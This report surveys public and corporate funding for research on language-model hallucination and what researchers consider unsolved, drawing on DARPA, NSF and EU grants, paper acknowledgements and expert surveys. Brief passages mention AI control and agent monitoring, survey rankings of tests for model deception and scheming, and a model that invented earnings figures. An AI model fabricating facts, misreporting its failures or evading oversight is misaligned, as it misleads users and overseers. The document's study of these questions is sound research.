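DARPA awarded $1.8 million to a team that includes researchers at the University of Maryland. The team plans to keep a model's answers stable when users phrase a question slightly differently, according to the university's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Soheil Feizi, one of the researchers, calls the goal a "certifiable safety net" for high-stakes uses such as law and medicine. This is reliability research in the sense of consistent results, which are not necessarily correct.

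DARPA's newest programme, AI Forge, is less directly concerned with factual accuracy. Developed with NSF, it covers interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), control (keeping an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly) and adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand deliberate attacks). DARPA (2026) took these three fields from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and presents the programme as a way to reduce the risk of research that AI companies might later invest in.

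In its request for information, DARPA described university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. Even the smallest would receive more than Luu or Hoang will in five years. The agency defined the problems at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen government chief AI officers.

NSF said the forum running the programme would open in summer 2026. By August, the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects.

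On its *AI Forge* page, DARPA promises AI that is "significantly more reliable and predictable", so the programme could easily be counted in a total for reliability research. A useful test is whether a project could succeed without reducing the number of false statements the model makes. A project on resisting attacks could, but CEDAR could not, because its stated purpose is to reduce hallucinations. An interpretability project might or might not, since some of this work resembles the probes that detect errors from hidden states.

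By this test, most AI Forge funding is for AI safety in general. A model that no attacker can manipulate may still get a birthday wrong, so spending on such programmes is a poor measure of spending on reducing factual errors, even though both kinds of funder use the word "reliable".

### A European model

The European Union funds work on factual accuracy as part of building new models. Its TrustLLM project set out to create open models for the Germanic languages, including small languages such as Icelandic and Faroese. The grant runs from November 2023 to October 2026, according to GSI's *TrustLLM* record. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinates partners in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Germany and the Netherlands.

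The Norwegian University of Science and Technology, one of the partners in the TrustLLM project, describes it on its website as "an answer to Generative AI hallucinations". The official objective on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, is much wider. It covers the collection of training data, efficient training, transparency, evaluation and factual correctness. Europe's independence in AI technology is another stated aim.

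CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* reports that by April 2025 the project's partners had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens of text in 17 Germanic languages and variants, and that the model did better than others such as Meta's Llama 2 7B. The partners had also built a platform for testing models in eight languages, a tool for explaining answers that rely on retrieval, and applications including a chatbot for medicine leaflets.

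The summary gives no error rate, so it does not show whether TrustLLM's models hallucinate less than others. Llama 2 was also nearly two years old by the end of the reporting period. The project may still improve accuracy in small languages, which have little text for models to learn from. It would be equally misleading to count its whole budget as hallucination research or to count none of it.

### What acknowledgements add

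Acknowledgements in papers reveal funders that grant databases miss. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (December 2025), for example, acknowledges computing power from four companies (Modal, Lambda Labs, NVIDIA and Patronus AI) and an NSF programme. One author also had a grant from Canada's national research council for science and engineering and a fellowship from SoftBank and Arm.

Much of this support is in kind. When a company gives researchers time on its chips, the gift may never appear in a grant database, and the paper doesn't state its value. Such gifts matter because training and testing models takes hardware that many universities lack. They also create ties between companies and researchers. Patronus AI sells tools for testing language models, so it has a commercial interest in how researchers define hallucination. This interest doesn't show that the company influenced the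 paper, but without the acknowledgement readers would have no reason to consider whether it did.

Foundations pay for some of the research on the companies themselves. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study in which Strauss and colleagues compared corporate and university papers. None of the five companies in the study is listed as a funder, which is useful because the study criticises them. But it covers AI governance in general, so only a small part of the foundations' money went towards understanding factual errors.

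Other funding statements name a single source. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) credits an endowment named after Joseph E. Aoun with supporting two of its authors. It also discloses that the team used OpenAI and Anthropic models for coding and proofreading, but does not state who paid for them.

The Technion paper on hidden states had both company and public money, while *CalibraRL* had support from China's national science foundation.

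Funding statements rarely give amounts, and a grant number does not show how much of the grant went to a particular paper. A paper can depend on seven grants, each of which can support ten papers, so adding up acknowledgements would count some money many times. Authors also don't usually thank their employer for their salary. In OpenAI's paper on the theory of hallucination, for instance, the funding statement covers only the academic author, Santosh Vempala.

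### Why no total exists

The American amounts given above, together with two further NSF grants, total about $12.4 million. This total is not an estimate of public spending, or even a reliable minimum, because nearly 60% of it is the maximum payable under one award, the Yale figure covers only one year, and the total leaves out CEDAR.

A fuller search is difficult because a grant's title may not mention errors even when the research is about them, as with two further NSF CAREER awards. *Verifiable Decision Support* ($634,658) deals with models whose advice is hard to check because they hallucinate and make logical mistakes. *Building Interactive Language Systems* ($599,997) addresses systems that give wrong or outdated answers in a plausible tone.

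Of the five NSF grants described here, only Luu's has "hallucination" in its title. A title search for that word would find $499,728 of the $2.93 million, or 17%. Searching the summaries would find more, but would also include projects that mention hallucination only to explain why language models need improvement. Kostikova and colleagues faced the same problem when they counted papers, and had to decide how much of an abstract should concern a limitation for the paper to count. Counting money also requires deciding how much of each grant to include, because a grant such as TrustLLM funds many things at once.

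Records can also overlap, so the same money may be counted twice. Hoang's award appears as "approximately $600,000" in his university's announcement and $599,989 in NSF's data. Joint programmes such as AI Forge could be counted twice if each agency reports the whole budget.

Some contributions never appear as research funding. Regardless of who paid for the work, the EBU study relied on broadcasters' journalists, and Zhao and colleagues relied on students for their check.

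Company spending is probably the largest research cost missing from public records, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this. The published cost of OpenAI's SimpleQA experiment covers the use of the models but not the researchers' time. Meta disclosed how many chips it used to train a small model for factual accuracy, but not how much they cost to run.

The companies themselves may not know how much they spend on reliability research in total. Strauss and colleagues note that research and product teams are increasingly integrated. A single training run may also improve a model's coding, politeness and recall of facts, so a company would have to decide how much of the cost to assign to each.

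## What researchers say remains unsolved

Several groups have asked researchers which problems are still open. One survey went to AI researchers in general, another to specialists in AI safety and security, and a third to researchers who had published on hallucination. None was meant to reach the doctors, lawyers, journalists and other users who have to deal with the errors.

### AI researchers in general

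Francesca Rossi of IBM, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, produced a report on the future of AI research with 24 experienced colleagues (AAAI, 2025). The society also surveyed the wider community on the same topics. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

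Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia led the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness. In the chapter, trustworthiness also covers whether people can understand a system, whether small changes disrupt it, and whether it behaves in line with human values. The chapter summarises the answers but does not reproduce the questions.

| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Factuality and trustworthiness are relevant or very relevant to my research | Over 75% |
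| Research on new neural network architectures is important for factuality | 73% |
| Research on external fact-checking tools is important for factuality | 70% |
| Research on new neural network architectures is important for trustworthiness | 77% |
| Enabling models to describe their reasoning is important for trustworthiness | 70% |
| Using understandable models instead of neural networks is important for trustworthiness | 61% |
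| Trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined | 59% |
| Factuality or trustworthiness will soon be solved | Around 60% disagreed |

The chapter concludes that most scientists are pessimistic about a solution in the near future. That is a fair reading, but the summary gives no date for "soon", and some of the other 40% may have been neutral rather than optimistic.

These percentages probably come from far fewer than 475 people. Only about 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and several percentages in the chapter on AI agents, such as 68.86% and 59.88%, would be consistent with 167 respondents. AAAI doesn't report how many people answered the questions on factuality. If people chose that topic because they work on it, the 75% figure overstates the share of AI researchers who do.

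The chapter also calls factuality and trustworthiness the largest topic in AI research, but it does not count papers. Counts by Kostikova and colleagues do not support the claim. In 2024, hallucination accounted for less than 5% of arXiv papers on language models, and their broad "trustworthiness" topic accounted for 12%.

In July 2026, the website AIhub posted a video in which Kautz, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM discuss the chapter. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists the subjects, which include the same remedies as the report: fine-tuning, retrieval, checking outputs and simpler models. The listing describes false outputs as "AI's toughest problem", but the phrase is AIhub's, not a quotation from a panellist. The discussion may have taken place before July 2026, since Underline's *The Future of AI Research* (2025) lists a webinar on the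 subject with Rossi and Etzioni on 17 November 2025. The video is therefore weak evidence of what researchers thought in mid-2026.

### Safety and security specialists

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which research would do most to prevent severe harm from AI. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. Roughly half of those who described their jobs were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

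Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they judged two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

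O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Multiplying favours areas that do reasonably well on both. An area rated 5 and 2 scores 10, while one rated 3.5 on both scores 12.25, although both average 3.5.

The table shows the top four of the 76 areas that received enough ratings, followed by four that bear on factual errors.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
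|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14–15 |
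| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| 66 | Retrieval-augmented pre-training | 2.60 | 3.75 | 9.75 | 4–5 |

None of the 105 areas is called hallucination or factuality. The closest are uncertainty quantification, which includes calibration, and retrieval-augmented pre-training, which trains a model to draw on verified documents. Respondents thought $10 million would achieve about as much in either area, but retrieval ranks much lower because they doubted it would prevent severe harm.

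The exact ranks mean little with so few raters. If one of the four had rated uncertainty quantification a point higher or lower in importance, it would have ranked about 28th or 43rd instead of 35th. O'Brien and colleagues also had to leave out 29 areas that received two or fewer ratings on either question, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. One of the omitted areas, "mitigating harmful outputs", covers misleading answers.

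The survey's respondents were more hopeful than AAAI's, and 52 of the 53 named at least one area as both important and tractable. But they were judging whether money would bring progress, while the AAAI respondents were judging whether a solution was near.

### Authors of hallucination papers

All 24 first authors who answered Kim and colleagues' survey work directly on the problem, and 19 of them put the same question first: does a model lack a fact, or does it have the fact and fail to use it? A model that lacks the fact needs more data or a search tool, while one that fails to use it may only need a better prompt.

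Few papers check whether an error occurs because the model lacks knowledge or because of how it was prompted or set up. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues examined, about 14 concluded that models needed outside knowledge. About 10 of those never tested whether rewording the question, changing the instructions or adjusting the model's settings would have removed the error.

According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) found that the proportion of papers that define "hallucination" had fallen steadily since 2021. About 40% of the researchers surveyed preferred the word "fabrication". People who publish on hallucination have already decided that it deserves attention, so a survey of them cannot show how it compares with other problems.

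### Agreeing on what to count

Without a shared definition of hallucination, two groups can study the same model and report different error rates. The organisers of the first SHROOM competition collected human judgements and concluded in *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) that hallucination is a matter of degree and that people disagree about what counts. Even the best systems misclassified one item in six, and the leading methods did about as well as random guessing on the more ambiguous items.

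Better detectors cannot fully solve disagreement among annotators over what counts as a hallucination. If three of five annotators call a sentence a hallucination, a detector that doesn't flag it is marked wrong, even though two annotators didn't flag it either. A benchmark could instead score detectors on how well they predict how many people would flag a sentence.

Kim and colleagues propose a test for short questions that have a known answer:

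1. Ask the question. If the answer is right, there is no error to classify.
2. If it is wrong, ask again in about ten other wordings that add no hints.
3. If any answer is right, call the error a semantic illusion.
4. If none is right but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, record "expressed uncertainty", which does not count as hallucination.
5. If every answer is wrong and confident, call the error a confabulation.

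They tried up to 30 wordings and found that about ten gave nearly the same labels (agreement of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Changing the randomness of the output also left the labels fairly stable. For the Llama models, the exact text of the answers matched only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

One weakness of the test is that it can count lucky guesses as knowledge. If a model guesses wrong on a question with four options, then guesses at random on each of ten new wordings, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and the test will record a semantic illusion. If the model is guessing a birthday instead, the chance is only about 3%. On questions that Kim and colleagues classed as semantic illusions, Gemma typically answered only 17% of the wordings correctly, and Llama 13%.

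The other weakness is that the test labels the question rather than the answer a user received. A model can answer the original wording with a confident falsehood, then express uncertainty when someone rewords the question. The test records this as expressed uncertainty, although the user who received the false answer had no warning. Kim and colleagues themselves argue that hallucinations are dangerous because they come without warning.

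Their October 2026 proposal partly answers the call for a definition, but only for short questions. It will have succeeded if other groups report the three categories separately and their annotators agree on them.

### Errors that survive every rewording

Kim and colleagues used their categories to retest 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two models. The remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were the hardest to correct even when the method supplied outside knowledge. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because an error counts as a confabulation only if rewording the prompt doesn't correct it, which rules out any remedy that works by rewording.

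More surprisingly, detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. A detector that flags "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" adds little, because the reader already has a warning. But such a detector could score well on a benchmark with many uncertain answers while missing the errors that matter most.

The models' hidden states gave better signals of confabulation than their written answers did, which agrees with what Tan and colleagues found with their probes. Hakkani-Tür of the CEDAR project also named stable, confident errors as a gap in current methods. The clearest sign of progress would be a higher detection score on confabulations alone, since an overall score can improve even when confabulation detection does not.

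### Abstaining without becoming useless

A lower error rate is progress only if the model keeps most of its correct answers. Results on short questions from the past two years partly meet this standard. Training with the University of Washington's reward removed most wrong answers on PopQA but few correct ones. On AA-Omniscience in November 2026, roughly 92% of the Gemini 4 Carbon answers marked either correct or wrong were correct.

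AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but users rarely give that instruction. Nobody has shown that a model can judge from an ordinary conversation how much caution the user wants. Small models can also become too cautious, like the version of Granite that stopped answering medical questions altogether.

AAAI respondents added the related problem of updating an agent's knowledge without making it less reliable. A model that correctly names a company's chief executive in March may give the same answer just as confidently in April, after that person has left. To abstain at the right time, it would have to recognise which of its facts go out of date.

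### Long answers and other languages

When OpenAI released SimpleQA, its researchers left open whether models that answer short questions accurately also write accurate long texts. This is hard to test because automatic checkers still miss many false claims, and Meta's team used the same checker for training and evaluation. Several AAAI respondents made suggestions about sources, including verifying facts against more than one. A convincing result would need people to check a sample of long answers against evidence that the training software had not used. Until then, researchers can't tell whether a model has become more accurate or has learned what its checker accepts.

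The surveys contain little about languages other than English. O'Brien and colleagues listed multilingual questions under fairness, where no area received enough ratings to be ranked. Only about 8% of AAAI's respondents were outside North America, Asia and Europe. The broadcasters' study found significant issues in all 14 of its languages, so the surveys' limited coverage does not show that the problem is small.

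The nine-language dataset by Sinha and colleagues is a start, but most existing detectors did no better on it than random guessing. A detector that beat guessing in Telugu or Malayalam would be progress, particularly if it were tested on answers that had each been labelled by more than one annotator.

### Agents that work in many steps

An agent that books travel or writes software acts on its own earlier output, so one error can spoil everything that follows. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and every step must be right, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Checking its work would raise the success rate, while building on a mistake, as models sometimes do, would make the damage worse.

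Oversight of agents ranked fourth in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and the nine raters agreed unusually closely. They rated tools that track what agents do, mainly to prevent harms such as data breaches and fraud. Such a tool would not necessarily detect a false statement that leads to no forbidden action. Because this work overlaps with surveillance, respondents suggested that funders prioritise monitoring outside direct government control.

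AAAI's chapter on reasoning calls for going beyond monitoring to guarantee that a model's reasoning is correct, particularly in agents that work on their own. Guarantees would be hard to obtain for open-ended work, so a more practical sign of progress is an agent that succeeds on every repeated attempt and reports accurately when it fails. Artificial Analysis now measures repeated success in one test. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the accuracy of failure reports improved in 2026, but without published rates they do not show how much improvement is still needed.

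### Work that experts cannot easily check

A person can look up a birthday but may need weeks to check a long proof or a large program. Specialists call the search for ways to supervise such work *scalable oversight*. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues rated several approaches:

- In *debate*, models criticise each other's reasoning and a human judge picks the better argument. It scored 4.10 for importance and 3.50 for tractability.
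- *Iterated distillation and amplification* breaks a hard task into smaller ones that people or programs can check. It scored 4.00 and 3.22.
- *Eliciting latent knowledge* tries to reveal what a model implicitly knows, much as probes do. It scored 4.25 and 3.25.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* trains a model on another AI system's judgements. It scored 3.10 and 2.80, and ranked only 69th.

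The low rating for AI feedback is notable because many training experiments on factual accuracy already use a language model to grade answers. Researchers can check the grader against known answers for short facts, but they cannot do this when neither the grader nor a person can reliably judge an answer.

Researchers can test these methods on problems whose answers they know but the human judge does not. If judges reach the right answer more often with a debate than without one, the method helps. But such tests don't cover problems that no one has solved yet.

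Companies also offer formal checks, such as the "automated reasoning checks" that Amazon Web Services announced in December 2024. These compare a model's output with a set of logical rules. The company described them as "mathematically sound", and AAAI lists them among recent approaches to factuality. If an airline's rules allow refunds for 30 days and its chatbot promises 60, such a check can reject the answer. But it can only guarantee that an answer agrees with the rules. It can't detect a mistake in the rules or judge a claim they don't cover.

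### Evidence from real use

Sakai and colleagues note that outsiders see only published material, which limits many studies of everyday errors. They searched for invented references in accepted conference papers, because rejected ones are generally not public, so they could not tell how many papers with invented references reviewers had rejected. They want conferences to publish reviews and rejected papers so that researchers can measure how well peer review filters out these errors.

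Chatbot conversations present the same problem on a larger scale, because only the companies hold the records. OpenAI took a partial step in 2026 by running a test on conversations that users had flagged. A random sample of conversations, with a published error rate for each type of use, would be much more informative. Some AAAI respondents argued that no system should be called simply trustworthy or untrustworthy, because so much depends on the user's aims and the setting. A single error rate for all conversations would hide those differences.

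### Will better models remove the problem?

AAAI supported its statement that factuality is "far from solved" with results from December 2024, when the best OpenAI and Anthropic models correctly answered fewer than half of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. (The AAAI chapter credits the benchmark to Google, but OpenAI made it.) Those results are now out of date, since by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly and GPT-5 reached 95% with web search.

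That rise is some reason for optimism, but Claude Opus 4.5 still hallucinated about 30% of the time on the HalluHard benchmark, even with web search. Better models with search have removed many errors on short questions, but not yet in long answers about obscure subjects.

The two sides may also mean different things by "solved". If it means that a model never states a falsehood, most AAAI respondents were right to be doubtful. Other respondents suggested that researchers should focus on risk and mitigation rather than "solving" factuality. This aim is more useful because an error rate that is harmless in a pub quiz could be fatal in a hospital.

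### Scoring or architecture

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for confident errors on tests that reward guessing, whereas 73% of AAAI's respondents wanted research on new neural network architectures. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, about 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

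These results do not show that researchers prefer new architectures to new ways of scoring tests. The AAAI summary lists six approaches to factuality: fact-checking tools, reinforcement, better data quality, data curation, synthetic training and new architectures. It does not list changing how tests score wrong answers, and the OpenAI preprint appeared six months after the report. Respondents could support several approaches, so the gap of three percentage points between architectures and fact-checking tools matters little.

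Neither side has decisive evidence. Kalai and colleagues tested their scoring rule on finished models, and ByteDance's one attempt to train a small model with stated thresholds failed. The AAAI chapter describes no new architecture that makes fewer factual errors. A fair comparison would require training the same design under two scoring rules and two designs under the same rule, all on the same data. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model will guess less often if it has learned more facts or if it loses points for guessing.

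### Safety or product quality

AAAI covered factuality in a separate chapter from ethics and safety. Anthropic treats honesty as part of alignment, while OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers hallucination and alignment separately. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues defines importance by harms on the scale of 100 deaths or $10 billion, which largely rules out a high rating for work on factual errors such as a wrong birthday, because no single error of that kind would do so much harm.

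However, small errors could also add up to $10 billion, for example if a billion wrong answers each cost someone $10. The survey's wording does not require the harm to come from one event, so a respondent who imagined a disaster and one who imagined accumulated losses could have rated the same research very differently.

The case for treating factual errors as a safety problem is strongest when a system acts on them or hides them, as when OpenAI's model invented earnings figures for a California county. It is weaker when a chatbot gets a film's release date wrong. Both are hallucinations, so classifying all hallucinations as safety problems, or none of them, misplaces some.

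If OpenAI treated factual accuracy as a safety requirement, it would have to decide how large an increase in errors, such as the one in the October update of GPT-6 Luna, is enough to stop a release.
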